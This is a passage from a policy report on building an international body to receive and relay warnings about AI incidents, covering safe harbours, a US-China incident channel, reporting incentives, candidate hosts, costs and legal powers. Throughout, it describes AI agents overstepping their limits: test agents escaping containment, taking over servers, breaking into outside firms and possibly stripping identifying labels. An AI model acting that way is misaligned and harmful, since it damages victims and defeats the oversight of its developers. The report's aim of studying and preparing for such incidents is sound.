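SAFE would therefore get information from many companies whose systems agents might attack, but from few that train the most capable agents. The Forum has the opposite problem. Amazon and Microsoft are involved in both. An international body could connect the two groups if both were willing to share their information outside the group.

### Why companies withhold information, and what might change that

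Companies often fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025) that mandatory reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replied that taking part would help a company show that it had acted reasonably. That argument may reassure a company with a good record, but not one whose staff ignored two alerts.

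The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from the legal consequences of reporting in good faith. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends one if reporting becomes part of regulation. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they cooperate. The European Commission has gone only part of the way, by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A sensible safe harbour would cover the report but not the underlying conduct, so that the payroll firm could still sue for its losses.

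Aviation offers the best evidence for this method. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA jet on the same approach hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting scheme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. Pilots and others have since filed more than two million reports.

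These numbers show that people will report their own mistakes to a neutral body that protects them, but not how many crashes the scheme prevented, because aviation improved in many other ways over the same period. An essay from the AI Incident Database credits much of aviation's safety record to the systematic study of past failures, but accepts that AI is different in important respects. One difference is that anonymity protects a pilot among hundreds of thousands, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, so competitors may still be able to tell which company filed a report if it describes the test. Anonymised near-miss reports would work better for the many companies that use agents than for the few that develop them.

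Legal immunity removes one reason for companies to withhold information, but experience in cyber security suggests that it isn't enough on its own. Companies also need to get something useful in return. A 2015 US law protects companies from lawsuits when they share cyber threat information in the approved way. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume shared through the government's automated system had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, though the protection stayed in place.

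A developer may also worry that its logs would reveal how it trains its models. Laws can reduce this risk by limiting what officials collect, keep and disclose. Under Article 78, authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. Both American states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. A trusted intermediary can also store the logs, as Georgia Tech did for the Conficker group.

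Competition law makes it risky for rivals to exchange plans. If three developers agreed to delay their models after a breach, a regulator might ask whether they had restricted competition. To reduce this risk, the Forum limits what its members discuss and how they use the information. The 2015 law went further by exempting the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust rules. The Forum's members have been willing to share information under its limits, which suggests that careful drafting can make the legal risk manageable. Developers would also face less risk if they reported separately to a response body than if they met to agree on a reaction.

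Embarrassment is harder to remove by law. The first company to admit a breach looks worse than competitors that kept quiet about theirs. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible companies for harm that the least responsible one causes. Requiring every developer to report incidents would help, because reports would then be routine. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary schemes in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. But a requirement works only if hiding an incident is riskier than reporting it. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

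Some reports would also teach readers how to carry out the attack, such as one describing exactly how a user obtained instructions for a dangerous virus. CERT/CC could keep the dnsmasq flaws secret until a fix was ready, but a jailbreak may have no complete fix, so its details might have to stay secret indefinitely. It would be better to share the warning without the method. Other developers could receive the suspect's account details and the type of request under a red label, while only the original developer and a few cleared specialists would have the actual text.

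### GovAI's recommendations, and the risk of useless data

In September 2026 GovAI published seven recommendations for the American states and the EU:

1. Require reports of near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
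5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth and fifth recommendations would help an international responder most. If every agent carried a verifiable label in its network traffic, the payroll firm could find the developer that night, and if a rule required developers to preserve data, the developer would still have the logs when someone called. But an agent that is already breaking its limits might remove its label, and a criminal would not add one. The recommendations also don't include a duty to warn other countries, so Bolivia would find out only if someone chose to pass the information on.

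The first recommendation is the most contested. Thierer warned that sweeping mandates can backfire and "not produce information that's all that useful", and preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The Forum also wants narrow definitions, with voluntary channels for near misses. Its members would rather not have the duty, but the potential number of reports partly supports their position. OpenAI searched billions of past runs to find the Medicare breach. If one run in a million contained some attempt to exceed its limits, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports from one company.

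Yet near misses may be the incidents an international body is least likely to learn about unless developers report them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that an agent that "probes a boundary and fails never gets published". A serious breach usually has a victim who may eventually notice it, but the developer may be the only one who knows about a near miss.

Regulators could reduce the number of reports by defining reportable near misses as events that an engineer can observe, such as an agent gaining control of a system without permission. National authorities would receive these reports and send the international body only those involving a continuing danger or a weakness other developers might share. The definition would have covered OpenAI's alert of 5 July, when agents had taken over an internal server, but not a blocked attempt to open a forbidden web page.

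## Whether rival governments would cooperate

A national authority that learns of a continuing danger must decide whether to warn other governments, including ones it regards as enemies. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is the best recent evidence that rivals might warn each other.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials had met earlier, in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The most significant came in November 2024, when Presidents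 Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that the proposal left out export controls on AI chips, which probably made it easier to accept.

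Within a week both governments had announced an agreement. The White House published the American text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
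| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), but the Chinese list of outcomes uses "AI" throughout (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The difference in terms matters little as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It matters more that neither text obliges anyone to use the channel, and that neither mentions the restriction to national security matters in Bessent's original proposal.

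Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

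Such a channel would suit a government that has discovered a runaway agent at one of its own companies. It would be less useful to a victim such as Hugging Face, which needed a way to ask whose agents had broken in. Bessent's account does not rule out such questions, but it includes no commitment to answer them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military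 AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reported that he ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. However, Voice of America found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks. On 28 November Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The Shenzhen talks therefore seem to have produced a spoken understanding about military AI but no public detail about the incident channel. By early December neither government had published which incidents should trigger an alert, who would staff each end, or how quickly the other side would have to respond. Staffing matters because Bessent and He are economic officials, so if an alert reached their offices at night, someone would still have to find an engineer who could interpret it.

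Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency happens. Regular test calls would help build that habit and show whether anyone answers.

### Reasons to stay silent

An alert can reveal what a country's AI can do and where its defences are weak. Suppose an agent at a Chinese laboratory escapes through an unknown flaw in widely used server software. If Beijing reports this, Washington learns that the laboratory's containment failed and that its model can find such flaws. It might also learn enough to exploit the flaw before anyone repairs it. The NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited a flaw of this kind. American officials would have similar worries about sending details to China, where rules in force since 2021 require companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours.

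Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes former American officials who support the talks and think they could give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably know this, which gives them a reason to say less.

The two sides may also disagree about who is responsible for an incident. Bessent described alerts about a government's own models, but anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. If criminals in a third country used one to run a computer worm, Beijing could argue that the incident was not its responsibility. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, China would find it hard to distinguish from American espionage, and the only assurance that nobody had instructed the agent would come from the US government, which China would suspect.

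The suspicion would sometimes be right. No government would use the channel to report its own spying, and a military operation that went wrong would also be hard to disclose. In 2017 the destructive malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies it. If a military AI agent escaped in the same way, the state that launched it would know most about how to stop it, but could not share that knowledge without admitting responsibility.

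The dispute over copying AI models makes cooperation harder. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, mention accusations of AI theft alongside the mistrust and rivalry that hinder cooperation. Twelve days before Bessent proposed the alert system, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A Chinese developer might supply evidence of copying by reporting a fault that its model shares with an American one. But copying also makes warnings more useful, because a model trained on another's outputs may pick up some of the other model's faults.

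Public rhetoric is a poorer guide to what the governments will do. In September, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, but Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that US and Chinese officials had just held their first AI dialogue.

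### When it pays to warn a rival

A government might still report an incident if it feared the danger would spread. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argues that Beijing has an incentive to support crisis communication on AI. Beijing worries that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and restrict Chinese access to them, leaving China's telephone networks and logistics systems exposed.

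Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com. That describes criminals using AI better than it describes AI agents escaping human control. But China's ministries have cited the risk of AI escaping control as a reason for adding 23 AI technologies to their export controls, according to EconoTimes.

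An example with invented numbers shows when such fears are strong enough. States A and B each discover a different weakness that affects AI models in both countries. Each state repairs its own models and must then decide whether to warn the other. A state that sends a warning gives away secrets and loses 3. If a state stays silent, the other country's models cause an accident that spreads across the border, and each state loses 8.

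| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A loses 3, B loses 3 | A loses 11, B loses 8 |
| A stays silent | A loses 8, B loses 11 | A loses 16, B loses 16 |

Whatever state B does, state A loses less by reporting, because it gives up 3 to avoid a loss of 8. The same is true for B, so both states report out of self-interest, even if they don't trust each other.

Now suppose each state loses only 2 from each accident. Each then loses 1 less by staying silent, whatever the other does. But each loses 4 if both stay silent and only 3 if both report. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An agreement could help both states, provided they kept to it.

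More generally, let *c* be the cost of sending a warning and *h* the harm that one accident does to each state:

- If *h* is greater than *c*, each state reports without any agreement.
- If *h* is between *c*/2 and *c*, both gain from an agreement to report, but each is tempted to break it.
- If *h* is less than *c*/2, both are better off staying silent.

Repeated dealings can make cooperation possible in the middle case. Suppose each state permanently stops reporting once it catches the other hiding something. When the harm from an accident is 2, a state that hides a weakness gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round. It therefore does at least as well by reporting honestly if, after each round, there is at least an even chance of another.

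This depends on states noticing when a rival stays silent, which they often wouldn't, because a near miss may leave no trace outside the developer's systems. It also depends on both sides expecting the channel to stay open through their next dispute. The example assumes that neither state welcomes harm to the other, which is optimistic for rivals.

The incidents most likely to pass the test are those that would spread widely, such as a self-copying agent or an engineered virus. A break-in at one company would usually fail it, because the loss of payroll records in a rival country does a government little harm at home. The US-China channel may therefore carry few messages, most of them about extreme dangers. Governments could encourage reporting by reducing its risks, for instance by keeping the agent's escape method in a restricted annex, as in the sample alert to La Paz.

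### How earlier links behaved under strain

FIRST has twice suspended members over political disputes. In September 2019 it suspended the Chinese telecoms company Huawei because of American export restrictions, which FIRST must obey as a non-profit incorporated in the United States. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended member teams from Russia and Belarus.

A suspended team loses access to the association's private exchanges, though colleagues abroad may still be able to phone it. Both suspensions came at a bad time for defenders, since many countries' phone networks ran on Huawei equipment in the first case, and the second came during a war, when cyberattacks and misunderstandings are more likely. An AI response body could face the same problem if its host country imposed sanctions on a member.

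Military lines between Washington and Beijing have failed because Beijing did not answer. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used its hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary.

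Beijing cut several communication channels with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, according to Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* (2023). Regular military talks did not resume until Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023, according to the US Institute of Peace. *Biden and Xi agree to restore military ties* (2023) quoted Biden as saying that if either leader called, "we'll take the call".

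Beijing has tended to show displeasure by withdrawing contact at the times when Washington most wants to talk. This is a serious problem for a channel meant for AI incidents, because the incident may itself cause the quarrel. If an American AI agent shut down part of a Chinese city's power supply, Chinese officials might refuse to take Washington's call, or might not believe that it was an accident.

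The September 2026 summit also produced a promise to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement gave few details. But it also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

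Other links between rivals have worked better. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft launched in the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The United States could similarly use Bessent's channel to tell China that an alarming event was not an attack.

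In a closer precedent, the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for questions about cyber incidents. In October 2016, more than two years after Russia annexed Crimea, the Obama administration used that link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The link still worked, though it is unclear whether the warning changed anything. Its staff were on duty around the clock and routinely exchanged arms-control notices, so neither side had to set up a connection during a crisis.

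### A club of allies, a line between two powers, or a universal body

None of these links would bring a warning to the payroll firm in La Paz. Smaller states could still benefit indirectly, since a warning that led a Chinese developer to fix its model would protect that developer's customers everywhere.

Smaller states also have information to offer. Like Hugging Face, a company in La Paz, Bolivia, might notice an escaped agent before its developer in California did. If Bolivia had nobody to call, the United States would lose that early warning too.

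A direct line between the United States and China would reach the governments with authority over most frontier developers. Few people would see each message, which makes sending one easier. It is also the only one of the three arrangements designed to stop an accident between the two countries from turning into a military crisis. But it would depend on relations between two governments that have often stopped talking, and it would leave out every other country.

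Allies trust one another more than rivals do and could share more sensitive evidence, such as an agent's logs. A club of the United States and its allies would also have covered the publicly identified victims of the 2026 breaches described earlier: an American company, an Australian government agency and a German website. This is weaker evidence for such a club than it looks, because breaches in rich democracies are probably more likely to become public.

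The club would have no direct contact with Chinese developers, which is a growing disadvantage. Roytburg reports that Beijing is using open-source AI to court the rest of the world. As a result, many countries outside the club may come to rely on Chinese models. If one of those models had a dangerous fault, the club could warn its own members but would have no established way to ask the developer about it.

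A universal body could warn any country with a victim. This would matter most for an AI-powered worm or a fault in an open-weight model, because nobody would know in advance which countries were at risk. But every warning would also reach more people, some of whom might work for governments that protect hackers. The body would therefore receive sensitive information less often than a club of allies would.

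| Incident | Club of allies | US-China line | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| American test agent enters an Australian agency | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| American test agent enters a Bolivian firm | Covered only if the club warns outsiders | Not covered | Covered |
| American agent disrupts a Chinese power company | Not covered | Covered, if Beijing answers | Covered, but probably slower |
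| Criminals run a worm on a Chinese open-weight model | Members warned, with no link to the developer | Two countries warned | All members warned, possibly including states that shelter the criminals |
| A state's own AI agent spreads out of control | Victims can compare evidence | The state responsible would have to confess | Victims can compare evidence |

A universal body would also face American opposition. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An office that only passed on warnings would have no power to control anyone, but its supporters would have to persuade Washington that it would not gain such power later.

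States could combine the three arrangements. The United States and China could use their own hotline for accidents that might look like attacks, and allies could share logs and other sensitive evidence among themselves. Both groups could then send every country's cyber team a short warning listing the network addresses to block and the passwords to cancel.

This would work only if the larger powers agreed in advance to release the short version. Otherwise US officials would have to decide during an emergency whether to trust Bolivia with a list of addresses, and the agent would stay in the firm's network until they did.

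## Who could host, pay for and empower such a body

An international emergency response body for AI incidents would need staff on duty to write short warnings for cyber teams around the world. Those staff would need an employer, salaries and legal protection for the confidential information they handle. The possible employers are the OECD, the United Nations, the network of AI safety and security institutes, an association like FIRST, and a new organisation that states create by treaty.

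### Five possible hosts

| Host | Membership | Legal mandate | Technical staff | Speed | Access to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mostly wealthy countries, without China | Can bind its members, but has no response role | Mainly economists and policy analysts | No duty desk | Voluntary reports from companies |
| UN, including the ITU | Nearly every state | Can convene and advise; the ITU helps countries set up cyber teams | Few people who test AI models | Slow to agree | Little |
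| Institutes' network | Ten founding members, without China | None of its own | The strongest on AI models | Fast at planned tests, with no shared duty desk | The best, through national agreements |
| FIRST-like association | Teams in over 110 countries | Only its members' rules | Strong on break-ins, weak on models | Hours | Through companies' security teams |
| New treaty organisation | Whoever joins | Whatever the treaty grants | None at first | Usually years to create | None until states or companies grant it |

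The OECD already has a reporting form, and Cormann has suggested that a response centre could grow out of it. The OECD Council can also adopt decisions that bind members without a new treaty. In 1988 it used one to require members to exchange information about industrial accidents that could cause damage across a border.

The OECD could host a response centre that includes China, even though China is not an OECD member. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has its secretariat at the OECD's headquarters but chooses its own members, and China joined in 2007. A response centre could use the same arrangement, but it would have to hire its own responders because the OECD has little experience of managing emergencies.

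The UN has broader membership than any other possible host. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) call this its comparative advantage in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) adds that the UN's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder.

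An association like FIRST could start soonest. FIRST's members already include security teams from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so some developers would be in the directory from the first day. But an association must obey the law of the country where it is registered, which is why FIRST suspended Huawei.

### What delegates asked for in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face two days later.

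Several speakers raised incident reporting in the session on safety, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, wanted countries to make their incident reports, terminology and risk categories compatible before the next Dialogue. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry warned that regulators abroad might never hear about a safety failure, and that the same failure could then happen in their own countries.

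Latvia's delegate gave the most concrete example. People gathering text for an open European language model had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network. Other developers may well have collected the same articles, but the delegate said there was "no channel to warn others". A coordination centre could have sent that warning without having power over anyone.

Other speakers were more concerned with who could report incidents and what the reports should include. The Centre for Responsible AI, at an Indian Institute of Technology, wanted a system that ordinary people could use. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted reports to describe the people harmed as well as the model.

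None of these speakers asked for a team that would act on the reports, but agreement on reporting itself may be fairly broad. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a study launched at an expert meeting in Geneva that compared the United States, China, the EU and five other countries. It listed incident reporting among the areas where their efforts converge.

The Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement, with no separate heading for incidents: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for international cooperation.

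The Dialogue could not run a response centre. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a non-negotiating forum that received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it meets for two days a year and that its mandate covers only one more meeting. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists that meeting for 3–4 May 2027 in New York. Delegates could ask for a centre there, but another body would have to create it.

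Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the safety session, have since called for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents "that arise after deployment" (Finlay (2026), *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). That wording would not cover an agent that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did.

### The institutes' network

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and a British minister told the Geneva meeting that the UK chairs it.

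The new name describes what the institutes do together. In one exercise, they tested language models with common methods, each institute in different languages, and compared the results. This builds working relationships among people who understand models, but tests can be scheduled months ahead, and nobody at the network is on call for emergencies.

Its members' access to developers is the main reason to consider it. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. However, these agreements are only with the American government and don't entitle British or Kenyan members to any access.

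The American institute's position is also uncertain. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. NIST, the institute's parent agency, has only a consultative role.

Countries outside the network may not accept it as a host. Pakistan's delegate complained in Geneva that "a small number of states and firms" were setting safety standards through institutes in which most of the world has no say. Such countries would more readily accept the network as a pool of specialists whom another host could call on.

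### China's new organisation

China has founded an organisation with a very different membership, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa, but not the United States, any EU country or Bolivia. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

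WAICO does not appear to claim to be an emergency response body. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building countries' capacity, matching suppliers of technology with countries that need it, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as technical standards, compatible systems and open-source software.

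China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that one Chinese research institute credits WAICO with "cross-border AI attack response". This outside analysis doesn't commit WAICO to anything, but WAICO's Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups, so its members could add a response centre later without founding another organisation.

WAICO shows that states can set up a treaty organisation within a year when one state leads the work and members take on few difficult duties. A treaty that forced developers to give access to their logs would take much longer. A WAICO centre might get better access to Chinese developers than any Western host, which would help countries that run Chinese open-weight models. However, it would have no obvious way to reach the developer in California.

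### ITU-IMPACT

Malaysia and the ITU have already tried to build a global response centre for computer security. Malaysia's prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, proposed it in 2006, and the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT) opened its headquarters in Cyberjaya, near Kuala Lumpur, in 2009. Malaysia provided about $13 million to start it. Under a memorandum signed in 2008, IMPACT became the operational home of the ITU's cybersecurity programme.

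IMPACT's Global Response Centre was supposed to give every member early warning of attacks. It combined threat data from security companies and gave experts in different countries a secure place to work together online. IMPACT also trained officials, ran exercises and assessed whether countries were ready to set up national teams. About 150 countries eventually joined, nearly twice as many as had teams in FIRST in 2017.

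The United States stayed out and opposed a larger role in internet security for the ITU, where governments make the decisions. The wider dispute split countries in Dubai in December 2012, when 89 signed a revised ITU telecommunications treaty that included an article on network security and 55 others, including the United States and most of Europe, did not.

Powerful states also had little reason to strengthen a centre that might expose their own spying software. In 2012 the ITU asked Kaspersky, a Russian security company and IMPACT partner, to look into malware that was destroying data in the Middle East. Kaspersky found Flame, a sophisticated spying program, during that search, and the ITU prepared a warning to its members. Three weeks after the discovery became public, The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame.

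Established response teams probably had a simpler reason to keep away from IMPACT. They already knew one another through FIRST and could get threat data directly from the security companies, so IMPACT would have added an intermediary. It had more to offer countries without a response team, which needed the training.

The partnership faded. The ITU continued to help countries create national teams and hold exercises, but without IMPACT. Experienced responders never came to rely on the centre in Cyberjaya in emergencies.

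IMPACT had many member countries, but most joined to receive help, and the centre needed information from countries that stayed out. The problem would be worse for an AI centre, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China. If 150 countries joined but those two didn't, the centre would have very little information to give its members.

### The CVE funding scare

Even a widely used body can run out of money. Security teams worldwide use the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue of software flaws, but the US government pays for it. On 15 April 2025 MITRE, the American non-profit that runs CVE, warned the CVE board that the government contract for the catalogue would expire the next day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment.

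The catalogue kept running, but members of its board announced a separate foundation and said they had long worried about relying on a single government sponsor. The EU launched its own vulnerability database in May 2025, though it had started work on the project well before the scare. If such alternatives stop using the same ID numbers, much of the benefit of a common catalogue will be lost.

CISA also sponsors CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon, so an AI centre there would start with the same dependence unless it found other funders. A centre could reduce this risk by capping any one funder's share at a fifth of the budget and keeping six months' costs in reserve. IMPACT's history also suggests caution about generous hosts, since Malaysia paid for a building but could not make other countries use it.

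### What a small centre would cost

By a rough estimate, a small round-the-clock coordination centre would need 30 staff and 10 million dollars a year. About 11 of the staff would cover two duty desks, one for a cyber responder and one for an engineer who understands AI models. Each desk needs about 5.3 people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee can cover about 1,650 of them after holidays, illness and training.

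| Work | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Two desks, always staffed | 11 |
| Specialists in AI models and digital evidence | 7 |
| Contacts with countries and developers | 5 |
| Secure computer systems | 3 |
| Law, finance and management | 4 |
| Total | 30 |

A body with 30 staff would cost about 10 million dollars a year. This estimate is based on the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has had an annual budget of about 25 million euros and roughly 110 staff, or around 230,000 euros (270,000 dollars) per person, including premises and projects. At that rate, 30 people would cost 8.1 million dollars. Secure equipment, translation and exercises would add another 2 million.

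Pay is the least certain part of this estimate, because the centre would compete with AI companies for engineers. If the 18 people on the desks and in the specialist team cost twice as much, the total would rise to about 15 million dollars. Both the original and the higher total fall within the 10 to 25 million dollars that Croxton and colleagues estimated for a national reporting hub.

The estimate leaves out the cost of testing models, which is far more expensive. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has a budget of about 66 million pounds a year. A centre that had to check whether a developer's fix worked would do better to borrow staff from such institutes than to build its own laboratory.

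Fifty countries sharing 10 million dollars equally would pay 200,000 each, which is trivial for Germany but harder to justify for Bolivia. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to help poorer countries take part in the Dialogue. A similar fund could cover those countries' dues to the centre. Developers could also pay, although a centre that relied on a few companies might hesitate to publish a warning about one of them.

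Governments may want more than warnings in return for their funding. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, they ranked capacity-building first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. A centre that also trained national teams would be easier to fund, but it would need trainers in addition to the 30 staff.

### Four legal powers

The legal basis a centre needs depends on what its staff may do. Willing partners can cooperate under a memorandum of understanding, a written arrangement that is usually not legally binding, but forcing an unwilling company or government to act requires powers granted by law.

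| Power | What a memorandum can provide | What needs a treaty or national law |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Voluntary reports on agreed terms | A duty on companies to report and on states to pass reports abroad |
| Publish warnings | Warnings that follow rules agreed in advance | A right to override a state's legal objection |
| Investigate | Access with the company's consent | Compulsory access to logs, staff and models |
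| Give orders | A company's promise to consider requests | Binding orders, with penalties |

Confidentiality complicates even the power to receive reports, which looks like the easiest to arrange. An intergovernmental organisation normally has immunity under an agreement with its host country, which protects its files from the courts, but a private association has no such immunity. If the payroll firm sued the developer, the firm's lawyers might demand the developer's report from an association based in the United States. Developers would know of this risk when deciding whether to report.

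CERT/CC publishes warnings without a treaty, and an AI centre could do the same with information it was free to share. A treaty would help when a government wanted information withheld. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization (WHO) can act on reports from unofficial sources and ask the country concerned to verify them. If that country refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other states. An AI centre with a similar right could warn Bolivia about an AI agent even if the US government objected.

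Investigators can already work with a company's consent, but the company sets the terms, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood Research. A national regulator can demand more. An international investigator could do so only if states agreed by treaty and then changed their own laws to give it access.

Even a strong treaty power may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member country. No member used that right in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a demand amounts to a public accusation.

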